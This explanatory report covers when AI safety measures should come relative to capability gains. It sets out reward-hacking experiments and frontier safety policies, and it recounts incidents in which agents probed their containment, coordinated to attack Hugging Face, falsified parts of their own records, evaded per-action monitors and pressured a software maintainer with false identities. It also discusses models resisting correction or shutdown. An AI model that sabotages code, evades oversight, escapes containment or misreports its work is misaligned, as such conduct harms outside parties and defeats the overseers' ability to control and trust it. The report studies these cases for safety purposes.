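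Pan and colleagues found sharp thresholds, while Gao and colleagues found a curve that people could extrapolate, partly because the two groups varied different things. Gao and colleagues mostly changed how hard they optimized and how good the reward model was, and they tried only two sizes of answering model. Pan and colleagues changed the agent's own abilities over a far wider range.

The tasks also differ. A traffic agent can switch to a different strategy, such as blocking the slip road, and the result changes at once. Gao and colleagues averaged the quality of answers to many prompts, and an average can decline smoothly even if individual answers go wrong abruptly. Their law is useful to a developer who knows how a system tends to go wrong and wants to know when to stop, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict that a larger network was about to start blocking the slip road.

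### From games to production training

Anthropic tested this kind of failure under conditions much closer to how companies build their models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it in environments from Anthropic's real training process where they knew cheating was possible.

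At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, its results on a range of misalignment tests became sharply worse, although nobody had trained it to do anything those tests measured. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The change was abrupt, as it was with Pan and colleagues' agents, but it happened during the training of one model rather than between models of different sizes.

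The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using chat-like prompts. It behaved well on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, where it worked with tools over many steps. An evaluator who had only talked to the model would have thought the training had worked. The problem here was a change in context, without any gain in capability.

Three remedies did work: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. Anthropic had supplied the information about cheating and chosen the vulnerable environments,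 so the 12% figure is weak evidence of how often a released model would sabotage anything. The difference between conversations and agentic tasks is more informative, since the researchers compared the same model in both.

### What happened on real systems

Models can sometimes tell tests from real use, but in some of the 2026 incidents they mistakenly treated real systems as part of a test.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a capability gain widened a system's options. The system was an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped at a barrier and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying, and it once spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that was supposed to contain it. Supervision also became less effective, because OpenAI's controls checked one action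 at a time and a series of acceptable steps could lead to something nobody would have approved.

Limited use inside OpenAI revealed these failures, which the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to do better. It then restored limited access with a monitor that follows the work from start to finish, and says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is a reasonable example of the iterative approach working, at least for failures that the developer can see and undo.

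In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI would score their work.

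In this incident, the agents changed what they could do and weakened the supervision over them. By dividing up the work, they achieved things that none could have managed alone. Chan and colleagues cite the incident as an example of how AI systems could get around containment and act outside their intended environment. Human errors also contributed, because many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and the software they shared wasn't designed to keep its users apart.

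The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents open internet access in a cyber evaluation, with the developers' misuse filters switched off, to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
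| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

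AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Newer agents could do more with the same access. Carlsmith illustrated this difficulty with Bob the contractor, whose employer's precautions would stop working if Bob became a better hacker.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorized access to three real organisations' systems during the company's own evaluations. Human error played the largest part in these incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, they did have access.

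The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, so these incidents aren't evidence of a treacherous turn. The models didn't need advanced techniques, because weak passwords and similar lapses were enough.

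### How much the incidents can show

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published after the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, describes the institute's own incident as one of several across the sector. The reports aren't enough to show how common such behaviour is.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Its three incidents involved 6 of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs reached a real system, so these figures don't show how often a model attacks a real system after reaching one.

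In AISI's table, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, a much higher rate than the other models, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity. AISI also didn't run the same tasks without internet access for comparison. Anthropic's three models faced different scenarios, and the company warns that this wasn't a controlled comparison. Its newest model behaved best, which could reflect better training, greater ability or a clearer clue that the target was real.

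Outsiders had the most access in the Hugging Face case, but it was still limited. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read or searched about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had selected most of these by looking for agents that used the main message board, so METR could say a good deal about the agents that joined in but much less about why most others didn't. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of their own records.

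The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. This is a serious gap because the right remedy depends on the cause. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged such behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

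The incidents resemble the experiments in three ways. The agents remained highly competent while doing things their operators had never intended, as the CoinRun agent did. OpenAI's persistent model found courses of action that weaker models had given up on, much as Pan and colleagues' larger networks did. Evaluations designed for short tasks missed failures that emerged over long ones, just as chat-like tests missed what MacDiarmid and colleagues found on agentic tasks. The experiments offer plausible explanations for the incidents, but they don't establish which one applies to each.

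Controlled repetitions would provide better evidence. OpenAI tried something close to this with its long-running model, recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and adding the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But a model may act differently each time, and OpenAI couldn't recreate the situations perfectly. To measure a safeguard's effect, the company would have to run each situation many times with and without it.

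## Whether safety must be built in before capabilities grow

OpenAI repaired several failures in its long-running model after limited use revealed them. People who think safety must be built in before capabilities grow doubt that developers can always do this. They argue that a capability gain may arrive before developers can finish a safeguard for it, that a capable system may resist or evade later changes, and that design choices are harder to reverse than to make.

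### Lead time

If a safeguard takes S months to develop and the capability gain that makes it necessary is G months away, work must begin within G − S months. People who wait for a warning sign that appears W months before the gain will be ready only if S is no larger than W. Rapid progress makes waiting riskier because it shortens W.

In this invented example, the safeguard takes 18 months, and the gain is equally likely to arrive after 12, 24 or 36 months.

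| Work begins | Safeguard is ready | Chance of being ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 18 | 2 in 3 |
| Month 6 | Month 24 | 2 in 3 |
| Month 12 | Month 30 | 1 in 3 |
| Month 24 | Month 42 | None |

Waiting six months does no harm here, and people might use the time to learn more about what to build, but waiting a year halves their chance of being ready. So the argument depends on how long a particular safeguard takes to build and whether anything can shorten that time.

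More capable AI might shorten the time that safety preparations take. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which preparations people can leave to later AI systems. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the past century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People wouldn't think or negotiate ten times faster, so preparations that depend on them would still take years.

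| Preparation | Can it wait for later AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | Later systems would search much faster |
| Dealing with nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, when better AI can help |
| Negotiating treaties and setting up institutions | No | This takes years, and AI may not speed it up much |
| Preventing a small group from seizing power | No | The group could use AI of intermediate ability, before anything better exists to stop it |
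| Getting rivals to agree to share the benefits | No | The winner has no reason to agree afterwards |

The last row depends on nobody knowing who will win. Until that is known, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of getting it all.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards for AI systems. Later AI could write much of the monitoring software, but a company would still need time to train the staff who respond to alarms.

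The advice about what can wait assumes that the later AI is aligned, so it can't settle whether developers can leave alignment itself to later systems, as some people in and around the leading companies hope to do. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they were asked to fix after the fact, which gives this hope some support. If that result is typical, AI progress could shorten S as well as W.

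But the study targeted known failures, and developers have to find a failure before they can assign anyone to fix it. Success on ten targets also provides little evidence about a system that hides its failures, or about whether each repair would hold in a wider operating context.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, raises a more basic objection. If people hand all alignment research to an AI, then building that AI is the last alignment work they do, and nobody will be able to correct it. He welcomes help from capable systems and thinks an automated process would be better than nothing if companies start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". Automated repair therefore weakens the lead-time argument for known failures, but developers still need another way to make the first AI researcher they rely on trustworthy.

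### Correctability

MIRI's *The Problem* explains why a capable system might resist correction. A system that reliably achieves difficult long-term objectives has to get around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plan when an opponent blocks it, but it never stops playing to win. If a system like this has the wrong goal, a developer's attempt to replace the goal or shut the system down is also an obstacle, because the system would then do less to achieve its original goal. MIRI concludes that developers won't always be able to improve AI through repeated correction.

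The evidence from 2026 doesn't show this happening. OpenAI was able to retrain its long-running model, and Anthropic found no sign that the models in its incidents were pursuing goals of their own. MIRI would not find this very reassuring, because it warns that the first systems to deceive their evaluators will do it badly and that observers may wrongly conclude the behaviour is harmless.

An attempt to repair a model can also fail even when the model isn't resisting it. The chat-like safety training that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried first probably failed on agentic tasks because it didn't cover the right situations.

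Early training may also be hard to overwrite. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites research which found that language models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining, and that this tendency increases with model size and the amount of data. If so, bad early influences would be harder to remove and good ones would last longer, which would be a reason to build safety in early even if no system ever resisted correction on purpose.

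The correctability argument also creates a problem for early safety work. MIRI expects many alignment problems to appear only in systems powerful enough to be dangerous. If so, researchers can't test solutions to those problems on weaker systems, and a safety property built in early may still fail when it is needed. MIRI doesn't think current methods can reliably give a system any particular goal, and wants governments to halt development.

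People who are less pessimistic can still draw the narrower conclusion that, of all the safety properties, acceptance of correction has the strongest claim to come first. If a system accepts correction, its developers can fix its other faults later, but they can't correct its unwillingness to be corrected if it is able to refuse.

### Cost

Safety engineers often claim that most safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. This is plausible for aircraft, since an engineer can move a fuel tank on a drawing in a few minutes, while moving it in a finished fleet means taking every plane out of service.

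The claim about early decisions is weak support for early work on AI. The number of decisions people make early doesn't show how hard they would be to change later, and that number depends on what counts as a separate decision. AI models also differ from aircraft because developers can keep adjusting all of a model's weights after building it, then give every user the new version at once. The claim is a reason to look for evidence from AI training, but it can't replace that evidence.

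Researchers have trained language models with safety measures introduced at different points and compared the results. These experiments vary the timing within the training of one small model, so they show how hard a model is to change later, but not directly whether safeguards have to come before a capability gain.

### Early experiments on pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million weights on about 3.3 billion tokens of text. Depending on the experiment, the goal was to avoid offensive language, personal information or badly formatted Python code. In their most successful method, an automatic scorer marked each sentence or line of the training text as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" mark when generating text.

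They compared using this feedback throughout pretraining with adding it for only the last half or the last tenth. The model with feedback throughout did best. In the personal information experiment, it produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 when feedback covered the last half and 0.0023 when it covered the last tenth. It also withstood hostile prompts better, taking ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a model with late feedback reached after one.

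However, the models that got feedback earlier also got more of it, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of extra feedback. The main comparisons didn't test whether the improvement lasted through further training.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion weights. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and added lessons in ethics and examples of refusals. They also put a warning tag in harmful passages, so that when the model later generates text, developers can discard continuations after which it is likely to produce the tag.

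All the models then received ordinary safety training, after which nearly every attempt to get harmful answers failed. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of material, in this case school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
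|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons in ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | About 8% |

The early measures remained much more effective after the mathematics training than the late ones did. Before that training, all the models had looked about equally safe, so a test at that stage would have missed the difference. The researchers also compared introducing the tags at different times. After the mathematics training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the tags had been in the pretraining text, compared with about 30% when they had been introduced only in the safety training after pretraining. This is the best evidence here for the cost argument, because the same measure worked less well when it was introduced later.

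Starting early didn't help with every measure. Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on ordinary web text did, probably because it had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

Filtering can be more useful for limiting what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered pretraining data to keep models from learning about chosen technical topics. Its full title describes the result as "tamper-resistant safeguards" for models that anyone can download and modify. This is compatible with what Maini and colleagues found. A model can't reveal what it never learned, but it may fail to recognise a dangerous request if it has never seen anything similar.

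### When is the best time to start?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of measures and the same size of model. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. In three of them, the measures began at the start, after 20% of the tokens and after 60%, respectively, and the model saw only safe text until then. The fourth saw only safe text throughout.

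The best starting point depended on how the researchers used the finished model. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% gave the most protection after fine-tuning on mathematics. When the researchers used the warning tags to steer the model, starting at the beginning was best. But even with steering, the models that started at 20% or 60% were much better at resisting prompts that an algorithm had optimized to break their safeguards.

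As in the 2023 experiment, an earlier start meant more safety data. Sam and colleagues point out that more data didn't consistently make a model safer, so timing itself seems to matter. They suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language, but they haven't tested this. Starting at the beginning didn't obviously reduce general ability. The average score on standard tests was 37.2%, compared with 35.6% for a start at 60%.

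Tice and colleagues worked with larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, trained on about 550 billion tokens. They suspected that models learn how AI is expected to behave from what people write about it. To test this, they removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. They added invented documents to the training text of two others, showing AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

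The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. They had written the extra documents to match only some of the scenarios, and used the rest to test whether the effect would generalize.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
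| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The benefit persisted after post-training, which was the same for all the models and included training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the matched scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

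But the documents about well-behaved AI didn't have to come early. In one version, the researchers introduced them only after the base model was finished, by training it on another billion tokens, half of which came from these documents. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout, though it had used about a tenth as many of them.

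The late change also took little compute. Training one of these models from scratch took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip designed for AI. If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, another billion tokens would take about 36 hours, not counting the work of producing the documents. A developer who had left the documents out of the original training could add most of their benefit with a small fraction of the compute needed to start again.

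The harm from bad documents was reversible too. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. This result is evidence against the idea that early mistakes in training are always hard to undo.

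The early improvement did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned when the researchers later trained them on narrowly unsafe material. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar problem when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. The early-improvement experiments also left reinforcement learning out of post-training, although leading companies use it heavily. The models in these experiments were too weak for realistic agentic tests, so they only had to choose between two written options.

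These experiments support putting some safety measures into pretraining, but they don't support a rule that earlier is always better. The warning tags worked much better in pretraining than afterwards, while the documents about well-behaved AI worked nearly as well at the end. Developers would have to test each measure separately, then test it again after any further training they planned.

### Learning safety from use

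The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect real-world deployment to limit how fast AI advances. If they are right, operating contexts will widen gradually, and people will have time to learn about safety from using the systems. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argues that an AI that books travel or drives a car has to encounter unusual cases before it can learn to handle them. Many of these cases come up only when organisations use it for real tasks. Collecting this experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system improves.

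The limit is strongest where mistakes are expensive. Narayanan thinks this helps explain why research tools became useful before shopping agents. A user can ignore a bad paragraph in a report, but an agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the user's money. He expects companies to hand more of their work to AI over decades, while people move to the tasks it still can't do.

Narayanan also argues that early safety measures can make society more fragile. If a measure keeps everyone away from a danger until the measure fails, people will face the danger at full strength with no experience of it. For example, if weak models spread widely, people can develop defences and strengthen them as models improve, but they will have had no such practice if the first model to escape control is very powerful. He therefore thinks people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself,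 and should not rely for safety on models being unable to do so.

Developers make a similar argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and using what they learn from each one to improve the next. OpenAI's repairs to its long-running model are a small-scale example.

Another reason to wait is that early work may prepare for the wrong kind of system. Conitzer describes a working group at an event in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws in ordinary software to making sure an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

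Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because people were imagining different outcomes. These included a stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers, an AI that builds and runs its own factories, and an AI that understands the world in ways people can't follow at all. Better software security would help a lot with the first and perhaps very little with the third. He also says that leading models have recently failed in ways he isn't sure anyone had clearly anticipated. If no one had, some safeguards could only have come after the failures.

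Early measures can also have drawbacks. Cotra asks Narayanan to imagine that a randomized trial in 2027 finds AI can guide high school students through making smallpox. People might then wish they had restricted the release of powerful open models in 2025, since nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded. Narayanan sees some value in preserving the ability to restrict models later. But he doubts the risk would justify restrictions without evidence that AI's advice is what would-be attackers lack, and he thinks governments would lose legitimacy by limiting people's freedom over speculative dangers. He would rather start with controls on the materials needed to make a virus.

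Learning from use works well when the first failures are small, visible and reversible. Narayanan acknowledges that he is assuming defences will keep up with attacks as both improve, and that clear warning signs will appear if they don't. Cotra doubts the first assumption because misaligned systems might work together against the people relying on them for defence. The second depends on measurement, and Narayanan says that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kind.

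### Widening the context without a release

Cotra's main reply is that companies can use powerful AI internally long before they release it. A company might put most of its effort into using AI to speed up AI research, and sell only enough products to keep investors happy. It could put off building a good personal assistant until its research had produced better systems that made the job much easier. The company's AI could then gain abilities and responsibilities quickly while the public saw only modest products.

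This would be possible if skills that a system learns from simulations, programming and work inside the company transfer well to the outside world. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, because he expects much of the learning to require deployment. He says it would be strong evidence against his view if a system learned a real-world skill such as driving or wedding planning almost entirely in a laboratory.

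His point about the consequences of mistakes suggests that the speed limit will be weakest in AI research. A failed experiment on a company's own computers usually wastes some time and computing power, and the next one can begin immediately. AI could therefore speed up research inside a company even if it remained slow to enter law or medicine. METR found, partly from evidence on unreleased models, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is consistent with this possibility. The 2026 incidents also show that a system can reach real targets during a test, before any customer has used it.

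Internal use still lets a company learn, as OpenAI did, and pause access without disrupting customers. But outsiders don't get the same warning, so the institutions that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect will need years to prepare would have less time. The company may also have less time to respond if the AI it supervises keeps speeding up the work.

In the conversation, Cotra asks how Narayanan would respond to company records showing that staff were quickly giving AI systems broad authority, including the role of team leader and control over purchasing and large sums of money. He says such records would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. The figures that companies published in 2026 don't show authority this broad, since Anthropic's figure for work led by Claude covers only research and development. Cotra and Narayanan both want outsiders to have access to such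 records, and Narayanan adds that this access would itself help make the change more gradual.

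## How developers and regulators plan for unpredictable gains

The leading AI companies have written policies that state what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 statement *UK AI Safety Summit* describes the basic idea as an if-then rule: if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place.

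To apply the rule, a company names a dangerous level of capability and tests its models at regular intervals. A model could pass that level between tests, so the company also leaves a safety margin by setting the tests' warning threshold somewhat lower.

### The first intervals and margins

Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the tests' warning threshold so that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that falls just short of the threshold may have four times as much effective compute by the next test, which would leave a further 1.5-fold increase before it becomes dangerous.

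Anthropic promised to stop training if a test showed warning signs and the safeguards weren't ready. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training began, but the forecasts were meant only to inform its executives and board.

The other companies chose different testing intervals. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary, OpenAI's first policy required tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's first policy, published in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but gave no figure for the margin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies' policies set conditions for halting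 development if safeguards were insufficient.

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's interval between tests was safer than Anthropic's. Language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so another ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less. If an ability were absent at one unit of compute and complete at three, tests at one and four units would miss the whole change, while a test at two might catch it halfway. A sixfold margin wouldn't help in this case, because it only works if weaker signs of the ability appear much earlier.

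### How large a margin has to be

Anthropic's margin only had to cover the gap between tests, because a pause would provide the time to build safeguards. A company that keeps training while it builds them needs a larger margin. If a safeguard takes time L to build and capability doubles every D, capability grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/D).

The next table applies this to three estimates of how fast METR's time horizon doubles. The last column allows for a gain that comes just after a test and goes unnoticed until the next one, six months later.

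| Doubling time | Safeguard takes 6 months | Safeguard takes 1 year | 1 year, with tests 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17 | 71 |

Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours, and the safeguard it needs takes a year to build. The company has to start work when the horizon is about 12 hours if it doubles every 207 days, or a little over two hours if it doubles every 89 days.

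The formula assumes that capability grows at a steady exponential rate, that the company knows how long the safeguard will take, and that there is a reliable scale with a known danger point. METR's scale stops being reliable at about 16 hours, well short of the danger point in this example. A discontinuous gain could also use up the whole margin at once.

Errors in D have a large effect on the required margin because D is in the exponent. If capability doubles twice as fast as expected, the required margin is the square of the planned one, so 8 becomes 64. AISI first estimated that capability on cyber tasks doubled every eight months, which implies a margin of 2.8 for a safeguard that takes a year to put in place. At the revised rate of 4.7 months, that margin would run out after seven months, five months before the safeguard was ready.

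### From fixed numbers to judgment

Anthropic found its own rules hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also didn't explicitly design the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), evaluation science was not mature enough to say precisely how large the margin should be, and the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The second reason is good, but the first is weaker, because not knowing how large a margin to leave is normally a reason to leave a generous one.

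Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A February 2026 rewrite removed this central commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

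Anthropic's policy now commits it to delay in two situations, both involving what the policy calls highly capable models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither situation covers a close race with careless competitors, although Anthropic gives that danger as its reason for the change. The company says it can still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

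Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between reports six months apart.

The company also publishes safety goals, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes are not hard commitments. It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. But Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

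Google DeepMind's policy also relies more on judgment than fixed intervals would. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a version in which a model reaching an "alert threshold" triggers a response plan, which company bodies such as a safety council then review and approve.

### Crossing the thresholds

OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's two main levels are High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, for models that could open up new ones. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

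OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had started building a safeguard in February that took a year to complete, it would still have needed five more months.

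The levels did influence OpenAI's decisions. It restricted work on Astra before it was sure of the rating, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. But the attack on Hugging Face came between the two ratings, and safeguards added at release can't prevent harm during a test.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if two years of progress happened in one, plausibly because of automation, and progress seemed likely to accelerate further. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year to meet that test.

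METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether progress has doubled. METR's baseline may also differ from the policy's, which is the fastest rate of progress sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The doubling threshold defines the "highly capable" models covered by the promises about delay.

In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required subjective judgments. Rather than rely on those judgments alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This seems a sensible way to use a vague threshold, since a report is much less disruptive than a pause and is useful even if the company has misjudged where the threshold is.

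### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their most capable systems during the second half of the year.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
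| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No date given |

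OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents. The August pauses came after the Hugging Face attack, and the company traced the September pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during training. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for testing in advance. Internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. A test of capability alone would not have found this behaviour. Epoch has since tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

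Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The delay didn't follow an incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety work.

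Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delays costly. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A company that stopped for a year to build a safeguard could lose its entire lead. The November delay shows that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage without a binding promise, but it isn't much evidence about what the company would do if a pause meant falling behind.

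### Waiting before the next round

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for slowing capability gains enough that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI.

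Ord suggests setting the speed limit by law, requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, but wouldn't by itself prevent an intelligence explosion.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate to wait 14 days before a new model starts work on the next one. He supposes that Anthropic might need only six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because the previous model can continue its research while the new one waits. Fourteen days is also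 far too short for a thorough evaluation, which takes months, but it does give staff a chance to notice obvious problems.

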